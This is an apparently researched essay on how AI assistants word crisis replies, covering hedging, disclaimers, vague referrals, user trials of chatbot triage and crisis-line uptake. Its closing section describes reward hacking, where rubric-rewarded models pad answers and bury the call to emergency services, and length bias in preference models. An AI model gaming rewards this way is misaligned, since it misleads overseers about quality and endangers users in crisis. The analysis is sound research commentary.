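Kim and colleagues also found signs that people who doubt an answer check it or spend longer on it. In the first-person group, participants did their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. In the impersonal group, they spent about 23 seconds longer on a hedged answer. Checking is sensible for a factual question with no deadline, but for someone whose alarm is sounding, it is the milling that warning researchers try to prevent.

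Hedges work best when they mark only the answers likely to be wrong, because a model that hedges everything can't help its user tell good advice from bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People accepted 34% of the wrong answers instead of 59%, and their acceptance of right answers barely changed. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of 42 were on right answers. Acceptance then fell by 16 percentage points on the flagged errors and by 18 on right answers, although neither drop was statistically significant.

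Other ways of showing uncertainty have less predictable effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays with 192 people who answered medical questions with AI help: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and red highlighting on individual words. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67% when no uncertainty was shown). Scores for each step made them less likely to open the linked sources. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate, so adding a confidence score to a crisis reply probably wouldn't help anyone decide whether to leave.

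An assistant that sometimes declines to answer because it is unsure may also make the people who most need its advice less willing to accept it. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), users who considered themselves inexpert became less willing to accept an AI's advice if it sometimes abstained, while those who felt expert became more willing. Most people whose alarm is going off presumably feel inexpert.

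All of these experiments concern doubt about facts. The participants were calm, and nobody told them to do anything urgent. "You might consider leaving" probably lowers the chance that the reader leaves, because it implies that staying is acceptable, but these studies can't show by how much.

### Disclaimers

A general disclaimer hedges every reply equally. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the line that chatbots typically display with detailed risk notices. Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad health advice.

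The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale and made people less willing to follow its advice. People did not become more confident about when to rely on it (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

That could be a good result for someone who trusts a chatbot too much. Among the participants who saw only the standard line, those who understood language models least also trusted them most. But the right time for such a notice is before an emergency. In a crisis reply, a disclaimer that lowers trust in the chatbot will also lower trust in "go outside", and one that doesn't will only delay the instruction. The experiment can't show whether the standard line lowers trust, because every participant who skipped the cards saw it.

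### Firm wording in public warnings

Emergency officials often have to tell people to act before anyone knows whether the danger is real. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000), a review about nuclear accidents, advises them to speak with certainty even about what they don't know. In its example, officials say that they cannot know whether the reactor will explode, and that everyone within two miles should evacuate now. The decision rule supports the same combination of doubt about the hazard and certainty about the action.

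Mileti and Peek write that certainty makes people more likely to comply. They base this on earlier disaster research, and Sutton and colleagues repeat the advice in their tsunami paper without testing it. Neither paper includes an experiment that changes only how firm the instruction sounds, so the advice has less direct support than its popularity among practitioners suggests.

The closest experiment changed the verb in cigarette warnings. *Testing the effects of certain versus hypothetical language in health risk messages* compared present-tense statements of harm with versions using "may", "can" or "will", in 317 adult smokers on low incomes and 321 middle-school pupils. Men believed more strongly in the health risks after reading the present tense than after the hypothetical wording, but women did not. For the pupils, "may" worked better than the present tense. These verbs describe the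 hazard rather than what to do about it, so the result is another reason not to worry much about saying "could be carbon monoxide" when the cause is uncertain.

Unclear messages can also make too many people act. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. Mileti and Peek report that 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. A reply that says "this is probably nothing, but it can be fatal" could discourage action or prompt too much of it, depending on which half the reader believes.

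Certainty alone is also not enough. PreventionWeb's *key elements of effective warnings* includes "Fire approaching. Evacuate now" as an example of a bad warning, although it contains no hedging. Mileti and Peek point out that some people may think evacuating means going to the front yard. PreventionWeb's better version names the fire's location and the road to take, and tells people not to stop to pack.

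### "Talk to someone you trust"

In mental health conversations, the equivalent problem is a referral that doesn't specify whom to contact. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) measured how often OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave such referrals. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with the model. Each client made seven disclosures in a set order, such as a job loss, hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The therapists then marked what each of the 829 replies contained.

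The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek some kind of help. "You should talk to someone you trust" would count as encouragement. But the therapists found a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in only 41% of replies.

The other 59% were not necessarily failures. One of the messages was "I just got fired", and a crisis line would have been an odd response to that alone. The odds of a specific referral were about 40 times higher after someone disclosed a past suicide attempt than after they disclosed hopelessness. For a typical therapist's ratings midway through a conversation, that means a probability of roughly 85% compared with 12%. Hopelessness is a risk factor for suicide, so 12% looks low, particularly when the same person has already mentioned other risk factors.

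As the disclosures added up, the replies changed in three different ways:

- The model acknowledged the risk more often. The odds rose by about 62% for every two further disclosures.
- It invited the person to keep talking less often. Invitations were rare to begin with, at 14% of all replies, and were about a sixth as likely at the seventh disclosure as at the first.
- It did not become significantly more likely to name a specific resource. The estimate actually pointed slightly downwards.

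The model's referrals seem to have depended mostly on the latest message rather than on everything the person had said. Near the end of such a conversation, a user could get a reply that named the danger, sounded kind and told them to seek support, but gave no number to call and didn't invite them to keep talking. Judd and colleagues worry that people will take the missing invitation as rejection. They couldn't test this because they had no real users, and OLMo is a single model from April 2025. Transluce found that newer and larger models connect people to human help more often.

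Vague referrals probably make people less likely to act because they leave the hardest part to the reader. Someone told to "reach out" has to think of a person, decide whether that person would mind, and work out what to write. People who have recently attempted suicide tend to find this kind of social problem hard.

Suggesting that the person contact "someone you trust" is still useful, because some people will never call a crisis line. The assistant can make the suggestion specific by asking who is nearby or who would answer the phone right now, and by offering to help write the first text message.

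### The case for hedging

The decision rule lets an assistant tell someone to go outside without claiming that gas is present, so the assistant can be as unsure about the gas as the evidence requires. This fully answers two good arguments for hedging. The first is that an assistant's confidence should match its evidence, a property known as calibration. The second is Mileti and Peek's warning that people who suspect officials of hiding part of the truth may stop believing them altogether.

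False alarms are a more practical worry. If 100 households each have a 10% chance of poisoning and the assistant tells them all to leave, about 90 will stand in the cold unnecessarily. The rule already accounts for this. Leaving causes the 100 households a total loss of 100 units and saves the ten with gas from a loss of 10,000.

A needless emergency visit is a much greater burden than a few minutes on the lawn, and it makes other patients wait longer. The rule can account for this if C includes the burden on everyone affected. If an ambulance and a hospital visit came to 50 units, the threshold for a 1,000-unit loss would be 5%, and an assistant that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would be giving bad advice. However, the rule needs numbers to work with, and there seems to be no published estimate of how many needless emergency visits AI assistants cause. In the test of ChatGPT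 Health, the assistant under-triaged about half of emergencies, so too little urgency is at least as serious a concern as too much.

Cautious advice can do harm that never appears in the chat. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a large field experiment at a Chinese hospital, which randomly gave some outpatients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot routinely warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Patients with access to it were less satisfied and followed their doctors' advice less. These weren't emergencies, but the experiment shows that caution can influence what patients do. An assistant that hedges about treatment but never about tests steers people towards tests.

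The simple rule doesn't account for the objection that warnings lose force through overuse, because it considers each warning on its own. A person who has left the house for three false alarms may ignore the fourth. One way to include this is to add the expected future loss. Suppose each warning makes someone 1 percentage point less likely to heed a later one about a real danger, and ignoring that later warning means a loss of 1,000 units. That adds 10 units to the 1 unit lost by going outside, for a total of 11. With a 10% chance of poisoning, the expected loss from staying inside is 100, so the warning still passes. With a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is only 5, so a warning that passed the simple rule now fails.

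Overuse is therefore a reason to give fewer warnings when the risk is very low. All eight small models, for example, recommended seeking help to a user whose energy levels hadn't changed. But overuse is a poor reason to soften the remaining warnings, because people can also learn to ignore "You might consider seeking support" if it appears in every reply.

It is unclear how quickly false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) notes that the evidence on trust was unclear when University of Washington researchers LeClerc and Joslyn ran an experiment on it. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, with advice from a decision aid that sometimes raised false alarms. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering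 the rate made no significant difference to compliance.

People followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost. Deciding whether to salt imaginary roads is not much like deciding whether to leave home at night, but this experiment comes closest of these to testing a firm recommendation given alongside doubt about the hazard. An assistant could similarly tell the user that the alarm may well be faulty, but that they should leave anyway.

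## How do people respond to crisis advice from AI assistants?

In the hedging experiments, people judged text that researchers had prepared. In a real chat, the user also decides what to tell the assistant, what to ask next and when to stop. The assistant can therefore give poor advice because the user left out something important, and the user may not use good advice.

### A trial with 1,298 people

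The best evidence comes from a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Andrew Bean (not the Bean who tested phone alerts), Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, one of which involved a student who gets a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. They chose a disposition, or level of care, from five options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

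Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. Three groups of participants could chat with an AI model for as long as they liked. The control group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios without any participant involved:

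| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with participants | Chose the right disposition, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

The participants who used these models did much worse. In each group, fewer than 34.5% of their answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right disposition. The control group did about as well on disposition and better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

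Using an AI assistant made people no better at deciding whether to call an ambulance than using the sources they already had. This was partly because the models chose the wrong level of care in over 40% of cases, even when given all the facts. But participants using GPT-4o or Command R+ also did clearly worse than those models did alone.

### Where the advice got lost

Some users never gave the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the user began with only part of it. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. One user whose scenario was gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

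A missing detail can reverse an AI assistant's advice. Two people given a scenario about a bleed around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room, which would have been wrong advice at any length.

Several users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The person with the carbon monoxide alarm did the same by asking about the battery. Narrow questions encourage answers about what the user already suspects.

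Participants also left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The study doesn't report how often this happened, but its other figures give a minimum. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users' answers contained one. So in at least 31% of conversations (65.7 − 34.5), GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition and the participant's answer didn't include one. That is nearly half of the conversations in which GPT-4o mentioned one. The minimum is higher for the other two models.

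Participants may have struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than random picks from the models' suggestions. Two of the users whose conversations the researchers read seem to have relied on how human the AI sounded, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

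This fits the idea that extra content distracts from the important part, but doesn't prove it, because Bean and colleagues did not vary the length of the replies or the order of their contents. A participant might have overlooked the right condition in a long reply, or read it and thought it unlikely. In a crisis reply, the disposition also matters more than the name of the condition, and Bean and colleagues don't report how often the models recommended the right disposition during the chats.

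A wrong phone number is worse in the first line of a reply than further down, because more people will try it. In one of the transcripts, a model recommended calling an incomplete US number and also "Triple Zero", the emergency number in Australia, although the participants were in the UK.

### Old models and calm participants

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and people now use much stronger models. Those models would probably do better with the full scenarios, but it is less clear whether they would do better when a user leaves out half the symptoms. The participants were also calm. They received £2.25 to imagine an illness, and the researchers acknowledge that the study leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms.

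There seems to be no published replication with current models and real users. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests medical triage chatbots on simulated users, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) had no human participants. Simulated users may be a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in their own scenarios, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the people in the study. How hard a scenario was for the simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for people. People may now benefit much more from these chats than they did in 2024, but nobody has shown that they do.

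### Do people use a crisis line they see online?

A few studies have measured what people did when a website or app showed them contact details for a crisis line, rather than what they chose on a form. None of these studies tested replies from an AI assistant.

Most people don't use crisis advice right away. For *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues ran an ad for the US suicide hotline next to searches related to suicide. Google showed it 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls from the page it linked to, or about one call for every 163 showings. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that a campaign of ads about suicide led to a crisis chat at a rate of 1.93%, and one about anxiety and depression at 0.38%.

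These low rates are hard to interpret because many of the people who search for such terms are students, worried relatives or people who have just read the news. A better comparison is the self-test for suicidal thoughts that about 3,800 people complete each month on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 70% of them score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024).

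People often don't follow up on referrals from human counsellors either. In a US study reviewed in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of callers whom a crisis line referred to mental health care went on to use it.

People can overlook a hotline notice even when it is prominent. Search engines often place one at the top of the page. Onie and colleagues think the notice was probably present for many of the searches in their study, yet people still clicked on an ad for the same hotline further down. They point to "banner blindness", the tendency of web users to overlook anything shaped like a banner. This supports the worry that users will learn to ignore crisis banners in chat apps, although reports from the US suggest that hotline notices have in some instances raised calls by 10%.

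Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied ten months of searches from the US, the UK, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The helpline notices made no measurable difference to what people clicked on or whether they searched for suicide again. But search logs don't record phone calls, so the study couldn't distinguish people who called the number from those who ignored it.

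The people in most danger may be the least inclined to respond. In a second campaign, in Australia, Onie and colleagues found that people clicked on 3.5% of the ads shown next to searches that stated suicidal thoughts or intent, compared with 6.3% next to searches for help. Putting 988 in the first line of a crisis reply makes the number easy to notice, but the person still has to decide to call.

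### Asking what stands in the way

One way to help people decide whether to use crisis services is to ask them about it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested this on Koko, a peer-support app available through services such as Facebook Messenger. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them got a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on as usual, while the app asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services.

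Only 21.8% said "very likely". The app asked the others what was putting them off:

- They just wanted to chat (53.1%).
- They didn't want anyone to call the police (42.5%).
- Their thoughts felt too intense (30.7%).
- They didn't trust professionals (19.7%).
- They didn't have a phone (13.7%).

Users could tap a reason to read a two- or three-sentence answer. Those who feared the police, for example, read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

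About 11 hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used one of the services. That is a useful gain from such a short exchange, but 59% of users never answered the follow-up. If none of them used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of about one person for every 23 in the treatment group. The results are also self-reported, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko.

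Van der Burgt and colleagues tried the same idea on the Dutch self-test, with people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. This time the tailored message made no difference to behaviour:

| | Koko | Dutch self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Who got a question about their reasons | Treatment group only | Both groups |
| Measure | Users' own reports, about 11 hours later | Use of a link straight afterwards |
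| Used a service, with tailored answers | 48.9% | 33.1% |
| Used a service, without them | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| Share of participants behind these figures | 41% | 63% |

The trials may conflict because self-reports are less reliable than clicks, in which case the Koko trial could have overstated the effect. Another possible reason is that everyone in the Dutch trial had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor before half of them got a tailored answer. If answering that question is what helps, rather than reading the tailored answer, the Dutch trial would find no difference between the groups even though the method helps. Jaroszewski and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own trial, in which it made no difference which reasons users read about or how many.

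The Dutch trial also ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". A third of the people who finished chose the helpline. Even counting everyone who dropped out as a refusal, the share was over a fifth, compared with under a tenth of the site's ordinary test-takers. The comparison is loose because the trial's participants had volunteered for a study. Still, a direct choice might work better than a phone number that readers can scroll past, and a question at the end of a chat reply is a similar prompt.

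In the Dutch study, people who read the tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55), but were no more likely to use the link in front of them. Most of the alert experiments measured only intentions, so their results may not show how people would act.

### When a short reply feels like a brush-off

The most serious objection to brief replies is that they can hurt. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts for the first time and gets back two lines and a phone number may conclude that even a chatbot doesn't want to hear about it.

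For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Over half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. A third had chosen AI because they feared people would judge them. About as many had no friend or professional available at the time, and others didn't want to be a burden. A reply that contains only a phone number directs such people back to the kind of help they were avoiding.

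Advice to "talk to someone close to you" can fail in the same way. In 40% of the accounts, the crisis followed a distressing event in a relationship, such as a death, an infidelity or a family fight. One person's only source of support was the boyfriend who was causing the problem.

The survey can't show how common these experiences are, because Ajmani and colleagues recruited through a mental health charity and accepted only people who had used AI in a crisis. Of these respondents, 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four described active suicidal thoughts at the time. The survey also didn't compare short replies with long ones. But many respondents went on to do something constructive, such as contacting a friend. The mental health experts the researchers interviewed saw the chatbot's proper role as a bridge to other people, which requires replies that the user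 is willing to answer.

Early chatbots' replies often ended the conversation. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) put ten suicide-related queries to five AI tools in early 2024, three times each. Of the 150 replies, 79% were supportive in tone, but only 24% gave a crisis line number and 11% asked a question. In addition, 4% contained anything from proven suicide prevention methods, such as advice on making a safety plan, which lists a person's warning signs and ways of coping.

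The tools differed in ways the averages don't show. ChatGPT's free version was supportive in 29 of 30 replies but never gave a phone number. It typically said that it was sorry, that it couldn't provide the help the user needed, and that they should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. Google's Gemini gave a phone number in 29 of 30 replies but was supportive in only six. It usually told users to talk to someone now, then gave 988 and the service's hours and languages.

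Leading models now nearly always refer users to help once they detect a crisis, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They are still relevant to length, because both kinds of reply were short and each lacked what the other had. ChatGPT's replies were cold because they said it couldn't help, and Gemini's because they didn't acknowledge the person's message. Neither usually asked the person anything. A reply of under 50 words could avoid all of these faults.

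### Does a warm reply have to be long?

Some evidence links warmth with length. In Rein and colleagues' tests, longer replies tended to score higher for compassion, though AI judges gave the scores. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants felt more heard (an average rating of 5.43, compared with 4.15) and better able to cope after AI replies than after replies from human experts. AI replies are usually longer than people's, so length might explain part of the difference, but the study didn't compare replies by length.

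Other studies suggest that 300 words are unnecessary. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three models, instructed to write 100 to 150 words, replied to people seeking support. The 500 raters liked the replies, but they were members of the public, not the people who had asked for support. Even 100 words is more than an urgent reply needs. The median comment that Shimgekar and colleagues collected from peers on r/SuicideWatch was only 11 words long, although many comments that short presumably do little good.

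Therapists were more critical of long replies than the public seems to be. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave 17 licensed therapists the client's side of two scripted conversations, one about a relationship and one that moved from depression to suicidal thoughts. The therapists wrote their own replies, then commented on replies from three chatbots without knowing which chatbot was which.

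The therapists wrote an average of 393 words in total, compared with 1,415 for chatbots. They asked the client to say more an average of 6.6 times, compared with 3.4 for chatbots, and made 3.0 suggestions, compared with 7.4. The therapists found the shorter chatbot replies more human, and one called them "easier to digest".

Therapists mostly avoid telling clients what to do, but they said that they become directive when someone is in danger, and they wanted the same in the suicidal conversation. The chatbots did roughly the reverse, giving advice about the relationship and then becoming tentative when the client mentioned suicide. One therapist objected to a reply that asked the client not to "hesitate to reach out to a hotline", and would have told the client that they needed to go to the emergency room. Another wanted the emergency number in the first sentence, because under high stress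 "you're not gonna be reading all of this text".

This evidence is expert opinion about chatbots from May 2024, and no client read the replies. In the suicidal scenario, the therapists ranked ChatGPT above the other two chatbots, even though they had found it robotic and its replies were longer than those of Pi, one of the two. They evidently cared more about what a reply contained than how short it was.

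Some users have asked for shorter messages. *Development of a Positive Body Image Chatbot (KIT)* (Beilharz, Sukunesan and colleagues, 2021) describes focus groups held to help design a chatbot about body image and eating disorders, with 17 people aged 13 to 18 and eight parents or carers. A 15-year-old said the information was good but "all kind of piled onto you", which could be overwhelming. Participants wanted the same information in smaller pieces, with a button for more. A parent recalled that detailed web pages had been too much in the first tearful days, and liked having a simple message with a link for later. Nobody in these groups was in a crisis at the time.

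The mental health first aid guidelines also warn against overwhelming people with information. They are for ordinary people who help someone in distress until professional help takes over. An AI assistant's role is closer to theirs than to a therapist's. Panels of professionals and people with experience of mental illness agree on such guidelines, which makes them a reasonable standard for a good reply but not evidence that shorter replies lead to more calls.

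### One short message and a question

The objection assumes that the first reply is all the person will get. In a chat, an assistant can give the critical element, ask one question, and leave everything else for later messages. For a user in the United States who says they are thinking of suicide, the first message might be:

> I'm sorry it has got this bad, and I'm glad you told me. Please call or text 988 now. Someone answers day and night. Is anything making you not want to call? You can tell me, and we can keep talking.

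That reply is 41 words long, with a 13-word lead-in. The question keeps it from being a brush-off because it shows that the conversation is still open. It also lets the assistant offer the one reassurance this person needs instead of a long list. If they say they are afraid of the police, the assistant can explain in two sentences what usually happens on a call, using current figures for their country. If they say they just want to chat, which was the most common reason on Koko, the assistant can tell them that the crisis line also takes texts. Among Koko users who said which service they had used, far more named a text line than a telephone hotline.

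Several kinds of evidence support this approach, but none is decisive. The Koko trial is the closest test, and its exchange had the same parts in the same order, with the crisis services first, then a question, then a few sentences in response to the answer. Therapists ask more and explain less than chatbots do. In the transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, users left out important facts and sometimes supplied them when a model asked. No published trial of people in distress has compared a short first message and a question with a single long reply.

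It is also unclear which question should come first. The therapists Scholich and colleagues interviewed would ask whether the person intends to act and has a plan, to judge the danger. Koko's question about using the services is gentler and moves the person towards a call, but reveals less about how urgent the situation is. Asking both at once, along with who is nearby and what has happened, would turn the short message into a questionnaire.

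In a physical emergency, such as when a carbon monoxide alarm is sounding, a question can do harm if the user stays put to answer it. Sometimes the assistant doesn't know enough to give the right instruction, as with the two people who described a terrible headache. It can then give the instruction and ask the question in the same message: "If the headache came on suddenly, call 999 now. Did it?" That way, someone who needs an ambulance doesn't have to wait for another message.

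When an assistant spreads information over several messages, some people leave before they see all of it. In the Dutch trial, 37% of participants closed the page before the end, although it should have taken less than ten minutes. An assistant can save breathing exercises or advice on finding a therapist for later messages, but not the crisis line number. The number also has to stay in view as the conversation goes on, since assistants sometimes give it early and then leave it out of later replies.

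A user may also not answer the question. A counsellor on the phone would notice the silence and speak again, but most assistants write only in reply to a message. The first message therefore has to be enough on its own for someone who never writes back.

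## Why do AI assistants write long, hedged replies?

An assistant could answer someone in crisis with 41 words and a question, but leading models typically write about 320 words. Much of this habit probably comes from how developers train assistants on choices between answers. The evidence for this explanation is much stronger for length than for hedging.

### From choices to scores

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. Preference training comes next:

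1. The model writes two answers to the same message.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a preference model, which gives any answer a single score, so that the scores match people's choices as closely as possible.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the chance that people prefer A is:

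P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose a preference model scores the two carbon monoxide replies. All the numbers below except the word counts are invented. The short reply is better, but the model has also learned to add 0.3 points for every 100 words:

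| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 61 | 300 |
| Quality | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Length bonus | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Score | 2.18 | 2.40 |

On quality alone, the long reply would win 38% of the time. With the length bonus, it wins 55% of the time.

That looks close to a tie, but the fourth step pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring answer, however small the lead. Over many thousands of messages, a slight bias can become a firm habit. At this rate, 167 extra words cancel out a lead of 0.5 in quality.

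The preference model also gives the whole reply a single score. Moving "go outside" from word 211 to the first line changes that score only if the people whose choices trained the model tended to prefer replies with early instructions.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from preference training came from longer answers. They trained a small Llama model on three preference datasets, then compared the scores of similar-length answers before and after training. If training had improved the content, those scores should have risen.

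For general questions, where people had made the choices, only 2% of the gain in score remained, and the average answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). The share that remained was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions, though the technical answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit before training.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the preference model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after ordinary preference training. The gap between the two methods was similarly small on the other datasets.

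Word count alone doesn't seem to explain the judges' preference. The length-only answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as those from ordinary training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training towards a target length, with the penalty for drifting, also made the answers more descriptive.

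AI judges also tended to favor longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, ranked models by how often an AI judge preferred their answers to a baseline model's, and developers could raise a model's rank by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the correction uses a statistical model to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the AI model being tested and the difference in length, and then estimates the win rate without the effect of length. This raised the leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than those voters did.

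### Newer preference models

More recent tests isolate length better by changing one trait of an answer at a time. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be wordier, vaguer or more list-like while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four preference models and three general-purpose AI models then compared the versions, and people judged 100 pairs for each trait.

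The preference models scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time and the list higher 89.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. People seem to prefer lists too. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, and in the data used to train them, annotators had picked the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. An answer like GPT-OSS-20B's table of five causes and five things to try would do well with these raters.

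The preference models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, and the models tended to give higher scores to broad statements that people liked less. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. That might help explain referrals such as "talk to someone you trust", although the test used questions about language-processing research, not questions from people in crisis.

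The study covered five traits, which also included jargon and flattery, and across all of them the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. Preference training can therefore exaggerate a mild tendency in people's choices, and sometimes go against what people want.

Length still affects preference models' scores in 2026, but longer answers no longer always score higher. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between answer length and its preference model's scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. An older model gave the padded answers higher scores, but several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes so low that a concise wrong answer scored above a wordy correct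 one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

AI judges also vary in the length they prefer. Most of the five in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Length bias is a well-documented risk of preference training, but developers who look for it can reduce or even reverse it.

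### A point for every item

Many developers now also train models with rubrics like those in DistressBench, and reward each answer with the sum of the points it earns. The criteria are easier to inspect than a single score, but adding up the points also encourages longer answers.

A hypothetical rubric for the carbon monoxide message gives one point for each of ten items. Five concern the emergency: going outside, taking everyone along, calling for help, staying out, and saying that the alarm and headache can mean carbon monoxide. The other five are the difference between a chirp and a full alarm, the end-of-life signal, the test button, yearly furnace servicing, and an alarm on every floor.

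The short reply gets five points. The long one gets seven, because it covers all the maintenance items and a lenient judge would accept its tentative advice to step outside and contact the emergency services. Even without that advice, the long reply would tie with the short one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained small Qwen models on medical rubrics, then tested them on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The smaller model's score for covering rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. In one, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, or roughly 360 words. Another answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried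 in text.

The researchers also showed the incentive directly, by editing 300 answers from the untrained model and seeing how the reward changed:

| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so by that standard, losing the most important advice barely affected the reward.

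Most rubrics give far more points for what a reply includes than for what it leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found that 90.2% of the points in their medical and science rubrics were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The share was 76.1% in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. A model can earn some of these points by adding a standard disclaimer, so rubrics can encourage caveats as well as length.

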